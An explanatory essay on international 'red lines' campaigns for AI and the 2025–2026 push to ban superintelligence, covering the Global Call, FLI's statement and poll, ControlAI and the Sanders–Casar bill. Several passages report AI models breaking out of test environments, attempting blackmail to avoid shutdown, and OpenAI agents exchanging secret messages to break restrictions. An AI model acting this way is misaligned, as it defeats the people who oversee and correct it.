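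Mass surveillance can be banned as a use of AI or as a behaviour of AI systems. A ban on the use would forbid a city to watch its streets with AI, though the same software could legally do other work. A ban on the behaviour would require an AI assistant to refuse to track the neighbours' movements for a householder worried about burglars. The second rule is much more demanding because the assistant has to withstand "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a system's safeguards.

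### The Global Call

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, two non-profits, manage the Global Call, which they launched on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people had signed by then, and the number has since passed 300. The signatories include 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure that they are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Its website gives examples of possible lines but says the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and that scientists and diplomats would have to define them. The table compares those examples with the two earlier lists.

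| Proposed limit | EU campaign | Beijing statement | Global Call's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Yes | – | Yes |
| Social scoring | Yes | – | Yes |
| Predictive policing | Yes | – | – |
| AI control of nuclear weapons | – | – | Yes |
| Killing without human control | – | – | Yes |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | – | Yes | Yes |
| Serious cyberattacks | – | Yes | Yes |
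| Self-copying or self-improvement without approval | – | Yes | Yes |
| Seeking power | – | Yes | – |
| Misleading designers or regulators | – | Yes | – |
| Posing as a human | – | – | Yes |
| Mass manipulation by superhuman persuasion | – | – | Yes |
| Sexual abuse material and manipulation of children | – | – | Yes |
| Systems that people cannot shut down | – | – | Yes |

The Global Call combines most of the European list with most of the Beijing list and adds limits that appeal to disarmament and children's groups. It drops some of the items that are hardest to define, such as power-seeking, and makes other lines more permissive. The Beijing scientists wanted no AI system to be able to carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. The Global Call's example prohibits only the "uncontrolled release" of such systems, so a government could keep one for its own intelligence service.

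### What a line makes people notice

A "red line" forbids everything beyond it and implies that the rest is allowed, or at least open to discussion. Supporters value this implication because it answers the charge that they are against technology. A CIVICUS Lens interview about the campaign is titled *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. But ARTICLE 19 warns that a narrow prohibition may suggest that only the forbidden uses are dangerous. Permissive rules can even encourage the uses they do not prohibit.

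A boundary also suits sudden events better than gradual ones. An observer could in principle identify when a system first copied itself without permission, but not the day when unemployment caused by AI became unacceptable. The Global Call's opening paragraph lists mass unemployment among the dangers, but none of its ten examples of red lines addresses it.

The organisers also present red lines as a minimum, "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". At the launch, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's director, argued that nations which cannot agree on what they want to do with AI must at least agree on what it must never do (reprinted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). The best evidence for this view is that in 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons,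 although their governments were competing in almost every other area of AI.

That agreement required little of either government, because neither wanted to give up control of its nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons, which are also on the Global Call's list of examples, are a harder case, and the Geneva talks ended in November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. A limit is more likely to be a common minimum if it forbids something no major power plans to do.

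Diplomats have long used "red line" to mean a threat. In August 2012 President Barack Obama said that using chemical weapons in Syria would be a red line for the United States. A year later a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and Obama was widely criticised for not responding with the air strikes many had expected. Syria did agree to give up its declared chemical weapons under a deal between the United States and Russia. Ahmet Üzümcü, who headed the international organisation that oversaw their removal, later signed the Global Call.

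Such a threat has an author, a target and a penalty, even if the penalty is unclear. The Global Call asks governments to restrain themselves and their own companies, so it needs another means of enforcement. It suggests national regulators and an international inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

In China, a red line is often an administrative limit that officials have to enforce. The best-known one requires the country to preserve at least 1.8 billion mu (about 120 million hectares) of farmland. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* notes that China also requires providers of generative AI to demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics, and says that such rules "essentially act as prohibitions". The director general of Reporters Without Borders, who signed the Global Call, presumably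 does not want that limit adopted worldwide. The shared phrase can make rival governments seem closer than they are, because one may have limits on surveillance in mind and the other limits on dissent.

### The case for leaving the lines open

The organisers considered mentioning extinction but decided against it because they thought the word would have kept most of the former heads of state and organisations from signing. The text warns instead that people may find it increasingly difficult to exert "meaningful human control" over AI. The organisers had tested their message on potential signatories and concluded that policymakers found loss of control more concrete than extinction. Loss of control is also an earlier stage of most of the disasters that worry people who fear extinction.

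The list of signatories suggests that this approach worked. Peace Movement Aotearoa, ChildSafeNet and the Chinese AI company Z.ai would probably not have agreed on a list of prohibitions, at least not quickly. The organisers might have lost the signatories who work for AI companies if they had insisted on banning any system that cannot be proved safe, and human rights groups would have had less reason to join a call limited to weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

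International law also offers a precedent for agreeing on the general aim first. In 1985 governments signed a convention on protecting the ozone layer that did not require them to cut any particular chemical. They added requirements to cut specific chemicals two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Supporters of the Global Call have suggested a similar "framework convention" for AI, whose members could add detailed rules later.

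However, the phrase itself may have done little to build the coalition. People may have signed because they trusted the organisers, admired earlier signatories or were alarmed by AI, and they might have accepted "binding limits" as readily. The organisers informally tested different ideas on potential signatories, without randomly assigning the wording. Supporters also cite a consultation for the 2025 Paris summit and a poll of civil society groups, in which respondents gave priority to "clear and enforceable red lines for advanced AI". Those results indicate support for the proposal but do not isolate the effect of its name.

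A wording experiment could test the effect of the phrase by showing everyone the same list of prohibited uses, calling them "red lines" for half the sample and "bans" for the other half. A second experiment could test the effect of leaving the limits unspecified by giving some people the list and others only the phrase. Polls on particular bans cannot measure either effect.

### The case against

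Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute has said that the call represents "a very strong consensus", according to Communications of the ACM. There is certainly a consensus that some limits should exist, but it is harder to tell how much agreement there is on any particular limit.

The organisers' best evidence is a series of six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six subjects "surfaced independently" at every one: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. But the workshops were part of the campaign, whose public examples already covered all six subjects, so they were not very independent. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) explains that the agenda of the London meeting that included one of the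 workshops built on the Global Call.

Mass surveillance is missing from the six subjects, although it was the central concern of the European campaign and is still among the Global Call's examples. Perhaps it came up at some workshops and not others. Even so, its absence shows the risk of signing an open-ended call. Digital-rights campaigners could help win an agreement on red lines that doesn't cover mass surveillance.

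Governments can also endorse a prohibition without changing what they do. The Global Call for AI Red Lines notes with approval that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance. The recommendation isn't binding. China is one of those members, and its police use face recognition on an enormous scale.

Another of the campaign's precedents, the UN Declaration on Human Cloning of 2005, is vague as well as non-binding. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". Governments that opposed all cloning could read this as a complete ban, while those that allowed embryo cloning for medical research could argue that it was compatible with human dignity. Even with that wording, only 84 states voted for it, with 34 against and 37 abstaining. Britain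 said it would continue to permit the research. The treaties on the campaign's list with clearer effects, such as those on landmines and chemical weapons, specify what they prohibit.

Murray Edelman argued that symbols can calm the public, and a declaration on AI red lines could be such a symbol. A government could sign one, receive favourable headlines and leave the definitions to a working group.

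### How precise a line has to be

Some of the Global Call's own supporters agree that vague lines are of little use. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* says a red line has to be precise enough for someone to test whether a system will cross it. It suggests starting with two boundaries, one around behaviour that is clearly acceptable and another around behaviour that clearly isn't. Experts would then work through cases in the grey area between them until little ambiguity remained.

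Self-replication is a relatively easy case because copying involves identifiable actions. Power-seeking is much harder, since a system might ask for more computing power to finish a harmless task, or write a persuasive answer because a user wanted one. The paper tentatively defines power-seeking as an action that makes the system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future, but that still seems to cover a good deal of ordinary work, such as installing better software.

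Once a line is clear, the paper proposes requiring developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross it, as the operator of a nuclear power station has to show that an accident is extremely unlikely. The paper expresses doubt that the developers of current large language models could do this, because the models are hard to inspect, they learn by imitating human behaviour, and people keep finding new jailbreaks. It argues that companies that cannot provide the proof should redesign their systems.

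Taken literally, this would keep many existing AI products off the market. AI companies mean something milder. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". OpenAI's safety framework, for example, requires the company to halt development of a model with critical cyberattack abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Seoul commitments allow a company to continue if its safeguards are good enough, an exception missing from the red lines in the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The Global Call nevertheless describes the companies' frameworks as early versions of red lines, so an OpenAI employee and a PauseAI campaigner can sign the same text while expecting different laws.

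### When ARTICLE 19 would not call for red lines

ARTICLE 19 found that some groups avoided explicit calls for red lines because they considered such calls politically hopeless or feared they would provoke a permissive law. This is most likely where a government has already invested in the technology. One campaigner warned that asking for a ban could be "the end of the conversation" and leave the group with no influence over the rules that followed.

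In such places ARTICLE 19 suggests asking for a moratorium or going to court under existing privacy and discrimination law. A moratorium gives campaigners time to gather evidence and win allies. Litigation is risky because a judge may decide that existing law is sufficient. The report also recommends finding out early what governments intend to buy. Several bans and moratoriums came only after the technology was in use and had harmed people.

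Groups that do call for red lines have to consider the details of the ban as well as its name. Exemptions "can swallow any rule", as the report quotes, and they often cover the uses with the gravest consequences, such as criminal investigations. The public may support them, because people who dislike face recognition in shops can accept it as protection against crime. ARTICLE 19 wants whoever asks for an exemption to prove that it is necessary and that no less intrusive method would work. The verb in a ban also matters, because a city that is forbidden to *buy* face recognition might accept it as a gift. Portland, Oregon, therefore explicitly ruled out donations.

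This advice supports the critics of vagueness, but precision has not always protected a ban from being weakened or reversed. EDRi and its allies asked for specific prohibitions, and the EU weakened them anyway. Some US cities reversed bans they had already passed. A precise demand makes a retreat easier to see, since anyone can compare the final law with the original list, but does not prevent it. ARTICLE 19 also sees an advantage in some flexibility. It criticises the AI Act's list of prohibited uses as closed and prefers lists that legislators can extend as technology changes, but concedes that this would also let a later government remove a hard-won ban.

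### Limits that companies set themselves

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove two bans from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War, one on using its AI for mass domestic surveillance and the other on using it for fully autonomous weapons. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter urging their companies to uphold the same limits. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites the episode as evidence that AI is already moving towards international limits.

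Anthropic's restrictions were more specific than anything the Global Call has endorsed, and the company risked a large contract for them. But they were terms of business between one supplier and one customer. ARTICLE 19 had said of earlier corporate promises that companies can undo them as quickly as they make them. It also criticised Amazon and Microsoft for pausing face recognition sales to police only in the United States. Anthropic's restriction on "domestic" mass surveillance raises a similar problem, because people outside the United States may also object to mass surveillance by the US military.

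### The end-2026 deadline

The Global Call's detailed plan is less ambitious than its headline demand. The appeal asks for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. The steps suggested on its website would instead end that year with either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments to launch them, and a treaty would come later.

The organisers hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026. Afterwards Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, warned that AI governance was "drifting into a void". In *Drawing the Line* (2026), the organisation announced that it would press for red lines at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that July. The organisers had wanted that meeting to produce a document defining the red lines.

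Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, used the phrase on 7 September, when he told the Human Rights Council that countries hosting AI and those in its supply chains needed "to come together around agreed red lines", according to Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful".

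Models had already done both. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that one of its models broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Published evaluations from more than one laboratory had also recorded models attempting blackmail. Türk's test is unusually concrete, but governments that adopted it would immediately have to decide what to do about systems that had already failed it.

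By then, lack of attention was no longer the main obstacle. At the General Assembly that month, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first signatories were six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two weeks later Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed. The first commitment in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. The companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, a promise close to one of the Global Call's examples. But the declaration set no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc (2026) reported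 in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, which helps run the Global Call, complained that the declaration was too weak.

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to "begin discussions". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he wanted a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he asked for it within a year, a period ending almost eleven months after the Global Call's deadline.

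In early December 2026, governments were still far from the enforceable agreement that the Global Call had requested. Guterres's proposal for risk management also differs in kind from a red line. It involves deciding how much danger to accept and which safeguards would reduce it, whereas a red line is supposed to rule some things out entirely. Guterres did demand one absolute prohibition at the summit, on machines that choose whom to kill.

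Vagueness probably wasn't the main reason for the missed deadline. The campaign against autonomous weapons had a much more developed proposal and twelve years of talks behind it, and the major military powers still would not commit to binding rules. But the open list made the Global Call easier to ignore, because it gave governments no specific prohibition to accept or refuse. A month after the Global Call's launch, the Future of Life Institute asked for a prohibition on one thing, superintelligence.

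## "Ban superintelligence": from open letter to bill, 2025–2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies for a six-month pause. Its Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 asked for a prohibition, which sounds far more drastic, but it attracted people who were unlikely to sign much else together. Signatories included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. (The institute funds Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.) The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed, counted 32,214 signatures in his post on the launch, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

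### What the sentence asks for

The letter's one-sentence demand is for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should not be lifted before there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and be able to control it.

The sentence calls for a "prohibition" but does not say who should impose it, in which countries or by when. The signatories did not agree that it was a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" in the launch announcement, which the institute reposted the following spring as Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). Similarly, a company may not sell a drug until a regulator accepts that it is safe, and this is not usually called a ban on drugs. But regulators let the company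 make the drug in order to test it. The statement prohibits *development*, so read literally, it would stop a laboratory from building a superintelligent system to find out whether it was safe.

Much of the statement's breadth comes from the words "not lifted before", which make consensus and public consent necessary for ending the prohibition but don't promise that it will end once both exist. This let people who want superintelligence eventually sign alongside people who never want it. Among the signatories, Yoshua Bengio described what researchers must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter, called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary".

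The statement doesn't specify how to judge whether either condition has been met. A "broad" consensus could mean two-thirds of AI researchers or nearly all of them, and the public could be American or worldwide. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to stop AI more or less forever. Voters do occasionally decide such matters. Austria finished a nuclear power station in the 1970s but never started it, because voters narrowly rejected it in a referendum. Unlike a referendum, the statement doesn't define what the public would be asked, who would be asked or how their answers would be counted.

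A short preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The launch announcement requires this only for *most* cognitive tasks. A system that surpassed everyone at mathematics, programming and law but often misread simple pictures might be superintelligent under the announcement's definition but not the preamble's.

### Agreeing about something nobody has built

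No voter, hospital or army used superintelligence in October 2025, so most signatories gave up nothing by opposing it. Campaigns against future weapons had the same advantage. The announcement also reassured people about the AI they already had by contrasting superintelligence with "controllable AI tools" for health, energy and education.

Because superintelligence does not exist, signatories can also attribute to it any features they dislike. The preamble lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to human extinction, and some signatories added their own. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained of AI that would "groom our kids" and "turn us all into slop junkies", and said this was what big technology companies meant by superintelligence. He was describing products already on sale, which the statement's definition does not cover. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National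 Security Council official, wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as a person.

Others signed in spite of the wording. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades. He would have written a different statement but did not want small differences to keep him from supporting this one. Mowshowitz felt the same, and he preferred the statement's target to that of the 2023 pause letter. In his view, opponents had used that letter for years to mock anyone who warned about future AI, as if they all wanted to halt AI at once. He interpreted the 2025 statement as leaving ordinary AI alone and forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence.

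### Dean Ball's objections

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House earlier that year, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued, among other things, that an effective ban would have to be global, because if only one country banned superintelligence, others could still build it. An organisation able to enforce a global ban would have "essentially unchecked power", which Ball thought would be worse. He suspected that the statement was pleasant to sign only because it left this problem out. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

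The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can agree on an aim before they work out a policy, and that Ball had assumed what the policy would be. Another participant pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without giving anyone such power. The landmine treaty is an example, but it also shows a weakness in this reply. The treaty is useful even without the main military powers, whereas a ban on superintelligence might fail completely if one capable country stayed out.

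Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the statement had opposed superintelligence forever. Waiting "until proven safe" worried him because he could not see how existing research could continue in the meantime. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, since the drafters had presumably added the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have stayed silent. Still, the objection makes sense, because a permanent ban on a distant machine requires nothing of anyone today, while a condition immediately raises the question of who will judge whether researchers have met it and what they may do until then.

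Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that reformers were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to implement. The cases also differ because reformers could point to children in mills and mines, while nobody can point to a superintelligence. Everyone knew roughly what the child labour argument was about, and legislators had to choose an age. Tegmark's comparison is a good defence of signing a call for a ban before its terms are defined, but it is not much help to whoever has to draft the law.

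Mowshowitz found Krishnan's alarm odd, because Krishnan had said he did not expect even AGI soon. On that view, a ban on superintelligence would have no practical effect for years. Mowshowitz expected any reasonable version to leave AI development largely unaffected for the next few years. Less than a year later, two legislators wrote a version that would substantially affect AI development within that period.

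### The poll, and the claim about 95% of Americans

With the statement, the Future of Life Institute released a poll, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, after they had read brief descriptions of "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI". Its three most prominent figures, 73%, 64% and 5%, come from different questions. In one, 73% favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development of AI and 12% opposed strong regulation. The 64% and 5% figures come from questions about how to treat particular levels of AI.

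| | Never develop it | Not until shown to be safe and controllable | Develop it as quickly as possible | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI | 30% | 34% | 5% | 31% |
| Expert-level AI | 17% | 40% | 5% | 38% |

Transformer gives the split of the 64% into 30% and 34%. The last column is simply the remainder.

The launch announcement describes the 64% as people who think superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe. That wording hides the fact that nearly half of them rejected superhuman AI altogether. Only 34% of respondents gave an answer resembling the statement's first condition, although the rest of the 64% would presumably support a prohibition too. It also hides the fact that the poll asked about "superhuman AI", a plainer term than "superintelligence", so the results don't show how people react to the campaign's own word.

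Tegmark went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He evidently subtracted the 5% from 100%. But 31% of respondents asked for neither a halt nor full speed. Some may have wanted steady progress under regulation, and others may have had no opinion. Many of them would probably dislike a race, so the share of Americans who oppose one is likely higher than 64%, though how much higher is unclear from these answers.

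The answers on regulation suggest that Tegmark's 95% is a mixed group. In the sample, 12% opposed strong regulation and only 5% wanted full speed, so at least 7% opposed strong regulation without asking for full speed. Tegmark's figure includes all of them. Sampling error is only about two percentage points either way for the 64% and one point for the 5%, too small to be the problem here. Tegmark could instead have said that nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose developing superhuman AI for now, which is a strong claim that the poll supports.

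The 64% still needs some caution, because it is hard to argue for building something before scientists agree it is safe, and the answer options mentioned no downside to waiting, such as a delayed cure for a disease or a rival country getting there first. The institute also described the technology to respondents beforehand, so the results show what people think after a short introduction, which most voters have not had.

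The poll's comparison between expert-level and superhuman AI is more useful to campaigners. The share of respondents who wanted a halt of either kind was seven points higher for superhuman AI (64%, up from 57%), but the share answering "never" was thirteen points higher. The more powerful system therefore increased the strength of opposition more than its extent. Nearly half of respondents (49%) expected superhuman AI within five years.

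### ControlAI puts extinction first

ControlAI, a campaign group led by Andrea Miotti, gives the reason for a ban before proposing one. Its *Superintelligent AI* opens by stating that top experts consider the extinction risk from AI to be on a par with nuclear war, and then that "we can prevent this risk by prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI". The first claim relies on the 2023 extinction statement, but not all of that statement's signatories wanted a ban. The AI executives who signed it continued to build more powerful models.

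ControlAI mostly approaches legislators directly because it believes most of them have never heard of superintelligent AI. Since November 2024 it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. It also helps members of the public write to their representatives, and it attributes its British support partly to thousands of these messages. More than 125 British lawmakers and more than 30 Canadian ones now support the campaign. ControlAI keeps this count itself, and the total is not evidence of whether a term other than "superintelligence" would have worked as well.

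It is harder to tell what the lawmakers support. ControlAI's displayed press coverage includes a December 2025 *Guardian* article about parliamentarians joining a "call to regulate most powerful AI systems", which is a milder demand than prohibition. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, signed the institute's statement and endorses ControlAI, but in her endorsement she asks for "appropriate guardrails" and an international agreement and does not mention a ban. Some of the campaign's supporters may agree with its warning about superintelligence more than with its call for a ban.

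ControlAI also has its own definition, telling visitors that superintelligent AI is more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Legislators will grasp the danger faster from this than from a definition based on cognitive tasks. But it is a worse test, because a system's power depends on what people connect it to and how far they obey it. The same program could meet the definition in one setting but not in another.

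On 23 September 2026, *Time* published Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, which urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in Washington.

### Two bills from Bernie Sanders

Sanders had already quoted the institute's statement in a draft bill released in March 2026, whose findings attribute the demand to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and "other technology leaders" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI. This was relatively easy to draft, because data centres already exist and the bill could define them as buildings, equipment and server racks. The statement's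 vagueness did no harm because the bill used it only as expert testimony.

The second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, used the slogan's own term to define an offence. Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. On X, Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", able to operate beyond our control. Voters can understand that description, but a prosecutor would have to prove in court that a system met it.

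*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the proposal, defined a system as superintelligence if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualified if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

Some of this language resembles an earlier bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) classes a system as artificial superintelligence only if it can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, performs at human level across most domains, and might be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control. That bill uses the definition mainly to tell the Department of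 Energy what to study and plan for, whereas Sanders and Casar attached prison sentences to a definition that is easier to meet.

| Where the definition appears | Level required | Compared with | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble to the 2025 statement | Significantly outperform | All humans | Essentially all |
| Launch announcement | Outperform | All humans | Most |
| ControlAI | More powerful | Any person, company or nation | Not specified |
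| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Match or exceed, plus autonomy and potential self-modification | Human performance | Most |
| Sanders–Casar summary | Match or exceed, or be able to disempower humanity | Human performance | A broad range |

The Sanders–Casar summary lowered the threshold in three places. It replaced the statement's "significantly outperform" with "match" and "essentially all" with "a broad range". Its "human" performance might also mean that of an average person, whereas the statement required a system to beat everyone. A system that only matches people is closer to what the industry calls AGI. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Walker. The ban might therefore have covered a model that customers could already use.

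Accounts of the full text, published on 23 September, describe a higher threshold. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) refers to AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains". Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) refers to systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks. If these paraphrases are accurate, the sponsors moved closer to the institute's definition within three weeks. Both accounts still include the alternative test, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity.

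### Traits that "could lead to" superintelligence

When a ban on development defines the banned system by its abilities, developers can break it unknowingly, because they often learn what a system can do only after training it. To address this, the bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six such traits, and having any one of them is enough for a system to be banned. They include a system's capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, and modify its own functions.

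Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw the leading laboratories' current models. The best evidence for this comes from the sponsors, who said in their own press release that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had also estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. A defender of the bill could reply that automating some research tasks differs from automating "the process" of research. A court might accept that, but a model would still only narrowly avoid the ban, because it must also lack the other five traits.

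Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. His statement and *Reason*'s criticism can both be true, since most AI software has none of the listed traits. But a listener may take "ban superintelligence" to mean banning a machine that does not exist, although the bill's clause on precursors applies to existing machines.

The sponsors also justified the bill largely by current events. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents gained access to the internet, exchanged secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. It also quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their systems outpaced their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to make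 them keep those promises.

### What else the law had to specify

The statement forbids only "development", while the bill also makes it illegal to possess, fund or deploy a prohibited system, even inside a company. The extra verbs close loopholes such as buying a superintelligent system from abroad. An individual could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty". Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. When the prohibited trait is one that "could lead to" superintelligence, this standard would leave an engineer guessing both what the system can do and where that might lead.

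A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban, grant charters to companies that build or sell advanced AI, and supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence. Work on advanced systems would stop until the department was fully staffed and had set rules. The bill sets the threshold for this pause at 10^25 computing operations in training, Stan reports. The 2023 pause letter had no figure, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill set its threshold for mandatory testing ten times higher. Developers can calculate training operations in advance, which makes the pause much easier to obey than the ban. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger, because engineers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing.

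The institute's prohibition could end when scientists and the public were satisfied, but the bill's ban on superintelligence is permanent, and only its pause has conditions for ending. Ball had said he could have accepted "never" in an open letter. Sanders lost the support of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, by putting it in a bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) agreed that the country needed an AI agency and perhaps a pause of several years, but he opposed a permanent ban by one country alone. He also noticed that Sanders's own post on X mentioned only the pause, which Marcus called "a defensible subset" of the bill.

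Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. Several employees of leading AI companies did endorse the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes a statement from one of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", seemingly meaning less than a permanent ban.

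Ball's original question was how to stop other countries. For that, the bill instructs the US government to seek treaties and use export controls. American companies would have to comply immediately, whether or not anyone abroad agreed to do the same. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry had objected to this.

Fortune thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders and Bannon had attended the same AI conference that month, but the coalition behind the statement did not produce bipartisan sponsorship for the bill. Unless it passes first, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar has already begun to promote a narrower bill. In November he posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on this might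 win some Republican votes.

Banning recursive self-improvement (RSI) would target an activity instead of a kind of machine, and inspectors could look for that activity inside a company. But few voters know the abbreviation, and the term still needs a legal definition, which the existing bill does not provide in its single use of the phrase. AI already writes code and runs experiments for its developers, so a pared-down bill would have to specify how much human involvement keeps that work from counting as RSI.

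### MIRI's "Do Not Accept"

In November 2026 MIRI brought the word "superintelligence" to cinemas with a campaign called "Do Not Accept". The campaign, made with the agency Don't Panic, consists of a video, a website and plans for outdoor advertising in New York. Its name refers to the terms and conditions that people accept online without reading. MIRI's chief executive said that the public had "never agreed to the risks" of the companies' race towards superintelligence. The campaign uses this familiar experience to express the 2025 statement's idea of "public buy-in".

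rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that neither the video nor the website defines superintelligence. Viewers who do not know the word may not understand what they should refuse, and some may confuse it with the White House's new name for AI in general. rcc's other complaint is about the reasoning. The video stirs up feelings about human extinction and then asks people to stop superintelligence, without explaining how one would cause the other. Most viewers already think extinction is bad, so the emotion persuades them of nothing new.

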